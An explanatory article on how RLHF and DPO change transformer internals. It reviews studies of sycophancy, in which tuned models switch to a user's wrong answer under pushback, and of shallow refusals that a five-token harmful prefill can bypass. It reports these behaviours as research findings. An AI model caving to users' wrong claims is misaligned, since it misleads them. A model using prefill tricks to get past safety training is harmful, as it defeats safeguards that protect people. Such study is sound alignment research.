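# Does preference fine-tuning change what language models attend to, or only what they output?

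## The question and the parts of a model it concerns

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in making a chat model, in which developers train a language model that already writes fluent text to favour the responses that people, or a second model that imitates people's judgements, rank higher. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). The training visibly changes the tone of replies and how often the model refuses or contradicts the user, but its effects inside the model are harder to see. It might alter which parts of a prompt the reply depends on and how information travels through the network, or it might leave nearly all of that processing as it was and adjust the words that come out at the end.

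Suppose a user writes "I think the answer is B" above a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is C. The reference model, meaning the model just before preference fine-tuning, answers C, but the tuned model answers B. Researchers call this sycophancy. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) write in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that it often becomes more pronounced after preference-based training.

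The changed answer leaves open what tuning did to the opinion's influence. To find out, a researcher can read the model's probabilities for B and C twice, once with the user's sentence in the prompt and once without it. The convenient unit is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. A lead of 3 for C means that C has about twenty times the probability of B. With invented numbers, two quite different tuned models could both end up at B:

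| | Lead of C over B, question alone | Lead removed by the user's sentence | Lead of C over B, sentence included | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 3 | 2 | 1 | C |
| Tuned model, case 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | B |
| Tuned model, case 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | B |

In case 1, tuning doubles the effect of the user's opinion. In case 2, the opinion has the same effect as before, but tuning changes how strongly the model favours C when the prompt doesn't include the opinion.

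In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured this on 13 saved versions of open models from five families. They call the lead on the bare question the "gap" and the amount by which the user's sentence reduces it the "push". The answer can flip to the user's letter only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Training after pretraining multiplied the typical gap by between two and twenty. The tuned models therefore switched to the user's answer after "I think the answer is B" less often than the models they started from, though the push was no smaller. In three of the families, the user's opinion even gained weight relative to a sentence that merely mentions the letter. A count of changed answers alone would have wrongly suggested that tuning taught the models to give the user's opinion less weight.

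That experiment can distinguish case 1 from case 2, but it uses only inputs and outputs. If the user's opinion has a larger effect on the answer, it might be because more information about that opinion reaches the place where the answer forms, or because the same information arrives and a later step amplifies it.

### From prompt to next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. GPT-2 medium, a small, older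 model still used in this kind of research, has 24 layers and a stream of 1,024 numbers at each position.

Each layer contains attention heads and a block of neurons. The heads come first. For the token at position i, a head computes a query vector from the stream there, and a key vector for every token up to and including i. The match between query and key, after a scaling step, sets the attention weights:

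aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query vector, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Because the shares have a fixed total, a head that gives more weight to one token must give less to others. The head also computes a value from each earlier token, which carries the content, and adds up the results:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the stream at position j and f is a fixed linear transformation, the product of the head's value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves are separable. Queries and keys settle which tokens a head draws from, while f settles what it takes from them and in what form it passes that on.

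The neurons sit in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Each neuron compares the stream at one position with its own input weights. The better the match, the higher its activation, which scales a fixed output vector that the block adds to the stream. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 of these neurons in every layer. The neurons and the final step process each position separately, so only attention heads move information from one token to another. If the user's "B" near the top of the prompt is to affect the answer at the bottom, at least one head has to move that information there, perhaps through positions in between.

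After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The log-odds of C against B are the difference between their logits. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that because every component adds its output to the same stream, each logit is a sum of contributions from the heads, the neurons and the original token, if the rescaling between blocks is treated as a constant. This sum shows which components directly favour B, and by how much, but it leaves out indirect effects, such as a neuron five layers later responding to what a head wrote.

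The same dependence complicates the claim that training "changes attention". Queries and keys are computed from the residual stream, which contains the outputs of all earlier layers. If training alters some neurons in layer 3, the attention weights in layer 10 can shift even if the matrices that compute them stay the same.

### What the training stages train on

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token, which produces the base model. This stage uses by far the most text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train the base model to imitate example responses, usually answers to instructions. Preference fine-tuning normally follows, with the SFT model as its reference model.

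*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard form of RLHF, in which people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. The reward model gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer one to the other. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model's weights towards higher scores. A penalty limits how far the language model's probabilities drift from the reference model's.

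DPO has no separate reward model. It takes a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. PPO trains on text the model generates during training, whereas DPO usually trains on text collected beforehand, quite possibly from other models. Several open projects then add reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass a program's check. A released instruct model has been through all the stages in its recipe.

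In these standard forms, PPO and DPO both work on the probabilities of whole responses and have no term for attention weights, neuron activations or anything else internal. The optimizer can improve the score by changing any parameter that developers have left trainable.

### Four meanings of "attend"

In ordinary speech, saying that a model attends to the user's opinion means that the opinion makes a difference. In a transformer, the phrase can refer to at least four measurable things, and some of them occur without the others more often than one might expect.

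One part of the model that the question concerns is the attention weight, the share aᵢⱼ that a head gives to a token. Another is the content that the head moves, which depends on the weight and on the size and direction of the vector it multiplies. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0 to the sum, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

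The gap between weight and content appears in real models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in missing words. Previous work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the marker that separates two passages, but that changing those weights did not affect its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found the explanation by measuring the length of the weighted vectors. The heads were collecting almost nothing from the marker, because its vectors are short and tend to be shortest where the weight is largest (the rank correlation was −0.69).

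Generative models have a similar case in the attention sink, a token, often the first, that receives much of a head's attention weight when the head has no useful information to move. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes how a near-zero value vector at that token lets the head barely update the residual stream. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing heads with high weight on the first token consistently made the least difference. If tuning moved a head's weight from the first token to a comma whose value vector was just as small, the attention map would look quite different, but the head would still contribute almost nothing. Conversely, if tuning changed f but left the queries and keys alone, the attention map would stay the same, but the head would move different information.

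The push measures context reliance, which is how much the output changes when a given part of the prompt changes. Context reliance can grow even if every attention weight and every head's output stays fixed, because a downstream neuron can respond more strongly to the same head outputs. Measuring it also requires a careful control. Yao and colleagues included the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which expresses no opinion about the answer. It produced between a third and three quarters of the push of their strongest sentence, in which the user insists on B, so a good part of what looks like deference to an opinion is an effect of the letter appearing in the prompt.

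Finally, the question concerns what a model's internal states represent. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read some property from the model's activations. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, asked whether base models already carry the internal signal that goes with giving in to a misleading hint. Most of their base models rarely gave in, which left few cases to learn from, so they used labels from the instruct models. They recorded the prompts on which each instruct model gave in and those on which it resisted, ran the same prompts through the base model, and tried to separate the two groups using only the base model's activations.

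For a hint such as "I think the answer is B", the separation averaged 0.70 across four families, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the hint deleted it was 0.54, so question difficulty accounts for little of the result. For the other kinds of misleading cue, the difference was close to zero. At least for explicit suggestions, base models seem to contain some of the relevant information but seldom act on it. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers apply activation patching, in which they copy an internal activation from one run into another and check whether the output changes to match.

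Of the four, only the attention weight is called attention, and researchers have long disputed whether such weights explain a model's output. Someone worried about sycophancy presumably cares most about context reliance.

### Readout change, gating and rewiring

A second distinction concerns the kind of change training makes. Suppose that in the reference model one head carries the user's "B" to the last position, where some neurons turn it into support for answering B.

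A readout change alters only how the final internal state becomes words. In the purest case, training would modify only the unembedding. Gating means that the same components do the same job at different strengths. The head produces a larger or smaller vector, or the neurons respond to it more or less strongly. Rewiring means that different components do the job, or that the original ones connect differently. For example, a head that was not involved before now copies the user's letter, or the original head now feeds neurons that never responded to it.

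The best-known example of gating comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, in which Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. They had first located neurons whose output vectors promote abusive words. After DPO, those vectors were nearly unchanged, but the neurons fired less because many tiny changes elsewhere had shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that activate them. Lee and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Jain and colleagues (2023), in which ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks produced thin "wrappers" in the late layers. Such a wrapper is closer to a readout change.

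The GPT-2 result fits neither option in the title's question. Tuning changed activity in the middle of the network, which in turn changed the output, so the change was not only in the output. "A change in what the model attends to" is also a poor description of neurons firing less. The sycophancy example is similarly hard to classify. If a neuron doubles its response to the user's opinion, that opinion matters more to the answer. Most people would call this a change in what the model attends to, even though every attention weight up to that layer stays the same.

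The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. A head whose contribution rises from almost nothing to a great deal could count as extreme gating or as rewiring, depending on where a researcher sets the threshold for a component being in use. Changes in attention weights can also fall into either category. A head that gives more weight to the same tokens for the same purpose has been gated, while one that starts using tokens it previously didn't, and for a new purpose, is closer to being rewired.

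### Why base and instruct models make a poor comparison

Many studies compare a base model with the released instruct model, mainly because developers publish those two versions most often. But the instruct model has gone through SFT, preference fine-tuning and sometimes RLVR, so a difference between the two models could come from any of these stages.

Models with public intermediate versions show that the same training stage can have different effects in different recipes. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models questions they could answer correctly, pushed back with lines such as "That's wrong!", and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer. OLMo-3-7B switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed steady through RLVR. In Tülu-3-8B, another open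 model with the same sequence of stages, the rate fell slightly from SFT to DPO.

Yao and colleagues got a compatible result with a milder challenge. The SFT version of Tülu 3 gave up correct answers more readily than any other version in its line. DPO lowered the rate, though it stayed above that of the Llama base model. Someone who compared only the base model with the final Tülu 3 would see capitulation go up, but attributing the rise to preference fine-tuning would be wrong, because DPO reduced capitulation.

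Gupta and colleagues counted the cases in which a misleading cue changed a model's right answer to the wrong one the cue suggested. In four of five model families, the base model had fewer than 4% as many such cases as its instruct version (11 against roughly 5,950 for Llama-3.1-8B). They attribute the difference to "alignment tuning", and a comparison of two checkpoints can't support a more specific explanation. A base model can also score low either because it resists cues or because it seldom picked the right letter without them and so had few right answers to lose. This may partly explain why Yao and colleagues, who measured how far probabilities moved, got a different result. Every base model they tested already responded to claims in the prompt and ranked the sources of those claims much as its tuned versions did.

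Even a base model may already be influenced by fine-tuned models. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the fifth family in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, gave in more often than the instruct version. They point out that Qwen's developers had used earlier instruct models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it, which might explain the anomaly, though their comparison can't test that.

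Comparing a tuned model with its own reference model isolates the preference stage, but the difference reflects the dataset as much as the method. When Blank and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 SFT model on pairs whose preferred responses came from a large Qwen model and whose rejected ones came from a small one, it gave in to pushback 35% of the time. When the labels were swapped, the rate was 0.6%. Lee and colleagues' study of toxicity is unusual in avoiding confounding from SFT, because they applied DPO directly to pretrained GPT-2 medium. However, this means their model never went through the instruction training that chat models receive before preference tuning.

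## What the training objective implies

Part of what the preference stage can do to a model follows from the mathematics of its training objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the RLHF objective as

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x))

Here x is a prompt, y a complete response, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that π generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and β scales the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

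This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. For a single prompt, the objective is equal to β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second can't fall below zero, so the best choice is π = π*. If β is 0.1 and one response earns 0.22 more reward than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about nine.

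DPO starts from the same solution. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The usual model of preferences, known as the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between two rewards, so the awkward Z(x) term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

L = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, θ the model's parameters and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each training step is larger for pairs on which the model has moved in the wrong direction relative to the reference.

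### Why reweighting fits any mechanism

The optimum looks like a pure reweighting of outputs. One could sample from it without any training by drawing responses from the reference model and accepting each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β) until one is accepted. This would leave every attention weight in the language model unchanged. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior and the optimum as the posterior after updating on the reward.

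The training objective doesn't imply that preference fine-tuning changes only what the model outputs, because the factor exp(r/β) can be a very complicated function of the prompt. Developers often build the reward model by adding a linear layer to the SFT model, so the reward model is a transformer with its own attention heads. In the sampling procedure, it processes the prompt separately. A tuned model has to produce the same distribution with one network, so it may have to collect information from the prompt that the reference model never used.

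The formula also fits any result of training. If a tuned model gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce, it is exactly optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that rewards of this form cover everything the Bradley–Terry model can express. *From r to Q* (2024) similarly concludes that, at the level of individual tokens, a language model is always optimal for some reward. A model in which training had changed half the attention heads would satisfy the formula just as well as one in which it had changed only the unembedding.

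*Differential Information* (Won, Lee et al., 2025) describes the information that tuning adds as the ratio π/π_ref, normalised over all token sequences. This usefully describes the change in behaviour, but two models with identical outputs would have the same ratio even if their internals were completely different.

### A test for context reliance

The optimum is more informative about context reliance, since that is a property of outputs. For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels again and the log-odds at the optimum are

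log(π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x)) = log(π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β

Now let x′ be the same prompt without the part of interest, such as the user's opinion. The effect of that part is the log-odds under x minus the log-odds under x′. Between the reference model and the optimum, the effect changes by

{[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [r(x′, y₁) − r(x′, y₂)]}/β

Suppose the reward is s(y) + c(x), where s depends only on the response and c only on the prompt. When two responses to the same prompt are compared, c(x) cancels, leaving a difference in s that is the same for every prompt. Fine-tuning therefore shifts the log-odds between the two responses by the same amount for every prompt, so the prompt's effect on those log-odds is unchanged.

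That is case 2 in the table of invented numbers near the start, where C's lead over B fell by 2 whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. In case 1, the lead fell by 2 only when the prompt included the opinion, so the reward must have depended on the prompt, favouring B by an extra 2β when the user had suggested it.

The c(x) term has no effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues show that a reward term that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimum. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) makes the same point about the loss used to fit reward models, because adding any function of the prompt to the scores leaves every comparison between two responses to that prompt unchanged.

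The test has to use log-odds, because probabilities can give the wrong answer. Suppose a response has probability 0.5 in one context and 0.8 in another, and tuning multiplies its odds by nine in both:

| | Probability, first context | Probability, second context | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.386 |
| Tuned model | 0.90 | 0.973 | 0.073 | 1.386 |

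The odds go from 1 and 4 to 9 and 36, so their ratio is still 4, but the gap between the two probabilities shrinks from 0.30 to 0.073. Someone who compared probabilities would report that tuning had cut the model's reliance on context by three quarters, when it had only made the response nearly certain in both contexts. Dividing the new odds by nine would widen the gap back to 0.30 and wrongly suggest that reliance on context had grown.

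Even log-odds can mislead if one side of the comparison is a group of responses. Suppose a model can refuse, answer briefly or answer at length, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in one context and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in another. If a reward multiplies the odds of the long answer against either alternative by nine in every context, the probability of refusing falls to 0.28 in the first context and 0.12 in the second. Context now appears to influence refusal, although its effect on the log-odds between any two of the three responses hasn't changed.

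The first token of a long reply raises the same problem, because it stands for every response that begins with it. *From r to Q* explains that the optimum for single tokens follows a Q-function, which includes the reward expected from later tokens, and that expectation depends on the prompt. The test is therefore exact for a complete answer such as "B" or "C", but only approximate for the first word of a paragraph.

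### Do real rewards depend on the prompt?

Any useful reward has to depend on the prompt, since a response that correctly answers one question is wrong for most others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how strongly the scores from released reward models depend on it. They had the models score each response with its own prompt, with a prompt from another example and with a generic instruction. Whether a response was paired with its own prompt had the largest effect on the score, 4 to 18 times the effect of which response the model was scoring.

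Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that standard training widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses while overlooking the prompt, which can make the reward model generalise badly to unfamiliar prompt-response pairs. For models that take images, the corresponding risk is a preference for certain wording regardless of the picture.

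Both accounts could be right. A reward model can give a very low score to an answer on the wrong topic and also add the same bonus for length or politeness to every answer on the right one. Replacing the whole prompt is also a much cruder change than adding one sentence with a user's opinion. Neither study establishes whether reward models favour B more when the user has suggested it, which is the dependence that matters for sycophancy.

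Real training also may not reach the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution. DPO also needs data that cover the responses a model might give, because a response that never appears in the data produces no training signal of its own. The loss can even fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely by a larger factor. Won and colleagues call this common effect log-likelihood displacement.

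Stopping early can break the invariance even if the reward ignores the prompt. Suppose there are only two responses and training can adjust their log-odds separately in each context. A plain reinforcement learning step on the expected reward moves the log-odds in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one response. This is 0.25 in the context where p is 0.5 and 0.16 in the context where p is 0.8. The log-odds move faster in the first context, so the effect of context shrinks for a while and recovers only as training approaches the optimum. DPO's first step on the same pair would be equally large in both contexts.

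A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on some prompts changes its responses to others. This probably happened when Blank and colleagues trained a model on neutral preference pairs and changed how often it gave in to pushback.

### The gradient on the final hidden state

The optimum only describes where training would end if it worked perfectly. To see what a single training step does, we can trace the gradient (the direction in which a small change would increase the loss fastest) back into the network.

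Let h be the final vector at the last position, after any rescaling, and let e_y be the output vector of token y, which is that token's row in the unembedding. The logit of y is h · e_y. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, work through the simplest case, in which the preferred and rejected responses differ in the very next token. The normalising terms cancel, leaving

log π(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x) = h · (e₊ − e₋)

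The DPO loss depends on h only through this quantity, so its gradient with respect to h is a negative number times (e₊ − e₋). Training reduces the loss by moving h towards the preferred token's output vector and away from the rejected token's.

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this to describe DPO as a shift along one universal direction, and also tests that description by experiment. If training added the same vector to h on every prompt and left the unembedding unchanged, the log-odds between any two next tokens would shift by the same amount in every context. A fixed shift at the end of the network is therefore the internal counterpart of s(y), apart from the complication with longer replies.

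But the gradient formula doesn't establish that there is only one direction. Jafari and colleagues note that the token pair varies between examples. The direction from "C" to "B" need not resemble the direction from "Sure" to "Sorry". A common direction would have to come from regularities in the data or from an approximation.

The formula is also exact only at the token where the two responses first diverge. Earlier tokens are identical, so their terms cancel. After the divergence, the model processes two different texts with different hidden states, so the normalising terms no longer cancel. Each later token in the preferred response contributes its own gradient, which lies along the difference between that token's output vector and the average of all output vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities. In a 200-token reply, most of the terms are of this kind.

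More generally, the formula does not imply that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes. In ordinary next-token training, the gradient on the final hidden state h is also a combination of output vectors, yet that training builds the model's whole attention machinery from random weights. The gradient on h describes which changes to the final hidden state would lower the loss. Training can lower the same loss by changing the unembedding (a readout change), by making a late neuron fire more strongly (gating), or by having a head in an early layer bring over more of the user's "B" (possibly rewiring).

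### The gradient on attention scores

Attention weights receive their own training signal. Using the earlier notation for attention heads, let sᵢⱼ be the score that the softmax turns into the weight aᵢⱼ, let vⱼ be the vector f(xⱼ), and let oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ be the head's output. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to oᵢ.

A small increase in aᵢⱼ alone would change the loss by g · vⱼ per unit. However, a higher score for one token also takes weight away from the rest. With that included, the gradient on the score is

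∂L/∂sᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ · g · (vⱼ − oᵢ)

A training step raises a token's attention score if the token's content would lower the loss more than the mixture the head currently collects. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives this for a single head with the usual next-token loss. No step after the definition of g depends on the choice of loss, so the result also holds for DPO and PPO. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (Litman, 2025) obtains an equivalent result from a different starting point.

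Suppose the preferred response agrees with the user's "B", and a head in the model divides its attention among three tokens. With invented numbers, g · oᵢ is −0.1 and the gradients are:

| Token | Attention weight | g · vⱼ | Gradient on the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's "B" | 0.2 | −2 | −0.38 |
| A word in the question | 0.3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| First token, used as a sink | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |

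Training moves scores against the gradient, so the user's letter gains weight and the other two lose weight. The sink loses a little, even though its content does no harm, because the head's current mixture is slightly better than no output.

The gradient vanishes only if the head gives the token no weight, the token's content is no better or worse than the mixture, or a change in the head's output wouldn't affect the loss. So preference fine-tuning generally pushes attention weights to change, even though its objective never refers to them. Because the gradient includes the factor aᵢⱼ, this push is weak for tokens that a head barely uses. That should make it easier to strengthen an existing connection than to open a new one, and so favour gating over rewiring. This is only a tendency, though, because common optimizers rescale small gradients.

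Training changes attention scores indirectly, by updating the query and key matrices that produce them. The gradients for these matrices sum contributions from every position and every training example, so the contributions may largely cancel if half the preference pairs favour more weight on the user's letter and half favour less. Jafari and colleagues show that the effect of a given change to the matrices on a score depends on the activations at both tokens, so the same change can redirect a head on one prompt and have almost no effect on another. Averaging attention maps over many prompts could hide such a change.

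The value vectors vⱼ receive gradients at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a head gives more weight to tokens with helpful content, and training then makes that content more helpful. They argue that attention often settles early while the values keep changing. If so, preference fine-tuning, which starts from a model whose attention has already settled, might mainly change the content that heads move and barely change their attention weights. But their controlled experiments are small simulations without a preference stage, so this is only a hypothesis about chat models.

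Jafari and colleagues' method shows that the loss does little to restrict which parts of a model change. They trained instruct models with DPO to express requested concepts, froze all the original weights, and allowed changes only through small additions to the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention heads. On Llama-3.2-3B, the result scored 1.62 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, against 0.97 for prompting. Preference training can thus work entirely through attention when nothing else is allowed to change. When every parameter is trainable, the derivations can't be used to predict how much of the change will occur in attention, because that depends on the data, the starting model, the optimizer and the length of training. Only measurements on actual models can show how far attention weights move, and whether restoring the old weights would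 undo the new behaviour.

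## Comparing outputs: how much can be reproduced without touching attention

The simplest measurements use only a model's outputs. A researcher gives a base model and its tuned version the same text, compares their next-word predictions, and checks how many of the differences a small change at the output could reproduce. Reproducing them this way wouldn't rule out a change in attention, but it would show how much of the new behaviour could exist without one.

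### The superficial alignment hypothesis

This line of work began with a claim about supervised fine-tuning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for the later stages, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If this "superficial alignment hypothesis" is right, a few examples should be enough to align a model.

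"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without preference training. Crowd workers compared its replies with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated its reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. This is evidence about how much data a chat model needs, but not much evidence about where in the model the change happens, since fine-tuning on a thousand examples can alter attention heads as easily as anything else.

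Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the reply so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the two models disagreed less as the reply went on.

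Llama-2-chat went through both SFT and RLHF. In two other pairs in the study, the tuned model had only SFT, but a similarly small share of tokens shifted, and many of the shifted words were the same. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on preference fine-tuning, and the study can't isolate what that stage adds.

The procedure also helps the base model considerably by giving it, at each position, the chat model's reply up to that point. The base model never has to continue from its own earlier output. When it writes a whole reply itself, it may repeat the question or invent new ones. The 77.7% measures how well it continues a chat model's reply, which is much easier than writing one.

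Lin and colleagues then showed that a system prompt and three example exchanges could make strong base models match or beat some tuned versions, without changing any weights. But a prompt works through attention, because the attention heads collect information from the examples. The result shows that much chat behaviour does not require new weights, but it does not show that the model's processing is unchanged.

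Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, came closer to changing only the output. They wrote a small rule-based language model by hand and multiplied its next-token probabilities by those of a pretrained model. The combination followed instructions, although the rules did not change the pretrained network's internals. They also found that fine-tuning on responses alone, with the instructions removed, produces instruction following. Such training can't teach a model to connect an instruction with its answer, so the base model must already be able to do so. Developers normally teach instruction following with SFT, and neither result involves human preferences.

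### Refusals and the first few tokens

Safety training seems a harder case, because the model has to treat some requests differently from others. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers. They then measured the KL divergence between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B at each token of those answers. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

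Qi and colleagues then forced the base models to begin with a refusal. Llama-2-7B normally gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time after the opening "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. They also tried the reverse with Llama-2-7B-chat. It gave no harmful answers in the ordinary test, but when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

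Their explanation is that neither training stage puts much pressure on the model to do more. People writing SFT examples don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF the model trains on its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the gradients. A base model already tends to continue a refusal once one has begun, so the tokens that begin it dominate the training signal.

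Different training can extend the effect to later tokens. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-chat on supervised data that included 256 harmful requests, paired with refusals that often began partway through a harmful answer. The five-token attack then succeeded 2.8% of the time. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found a comparable result within DPO. A staged curriculum raised the paper's measure of unsafe-token suppression, averaged over positions 20 to 100, from 3.3 under standard DPO to 9.0.

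A change confined to the first tokens of a reply can still involve every layer of the network. The model has to use the content of the request to choose its first token, such as "I" in "I cannot" when asked for help with a burglary or "Sure" when asked for a recipe. Some attention heads must carry that content to the last position of the prompt, and the KL curve can't show whether tuning changed those heads.

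A model may still be keeping track of the harm late in a reply, even when the difference in output there is small. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examined the hidden state there. The signal of harmfulness was easy to read and became clearer as the response went on.

### Retraining only the final layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested directly how far a readout change can go. They froze all the transformer layers of a base model and trained only an addition to its final linear layer, the unembedding, so that its predictions would imitate those of the chat model. With f_b and f_a for the layers of the base and aligned models, and W_b and W_a for their final matrices, the two next-token distributions are

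P_b = softmax((W_b + ΔW) f_b(xₜ)) and P_a = softmax(W_a f_a(xₜ))

where xₜ is the prompt and the reply so far. Training adjusts ΔW alone to minimise

L = Σₜ KL(P_a ‖ P_b)

The training questions came from four benchmarks: GSM (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), AdvBench (harmful requests) and Toxigen (prompts that may draw out toxic text). The test used other questions from the same four sets. For Llama-2 the results were:

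| Model | GSM, accuracy | TruthfulQA, true and informative | AdvBench, harmful share | Toxigen, toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B base | 0.037 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 7B base, new final layer | 0.140 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7B chat | 0.230 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 13B base | 0.066 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 13B base, new final layer | 0.226 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 13B chat | 0.324 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

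The new layer removed all the measured harm and toxicity. In mathematics it recovered 53% of the chat model's gain at 7B and 62% at 13B. On TruthfulQA it recovered 94% and 67%, although that test and AdvBench had only 100 questions each. In other model families it recovered less of the gain in mathematics, about a quarter for Mistral-7B and 38% for a 3B Qwen model.

Chen and colleagues also tried a linear map that received only the base model's highest output scores, without the final hidden state. They trained it on the 7B pair and attached it to the 13B base model. The 13B model then gave no answers in the most harmful category on AdvBench, and its GSM accuracy rose from 0.066 to 0.168. At least some of what the chat model learned is therefore general enough to work on another model's output scores.

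The position-by-position comparison fits the earlier studies. Across 100 test responses, the base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens. The new final layer brought the KL divergence there close to zero, but it removed less of the difference later in the responses.

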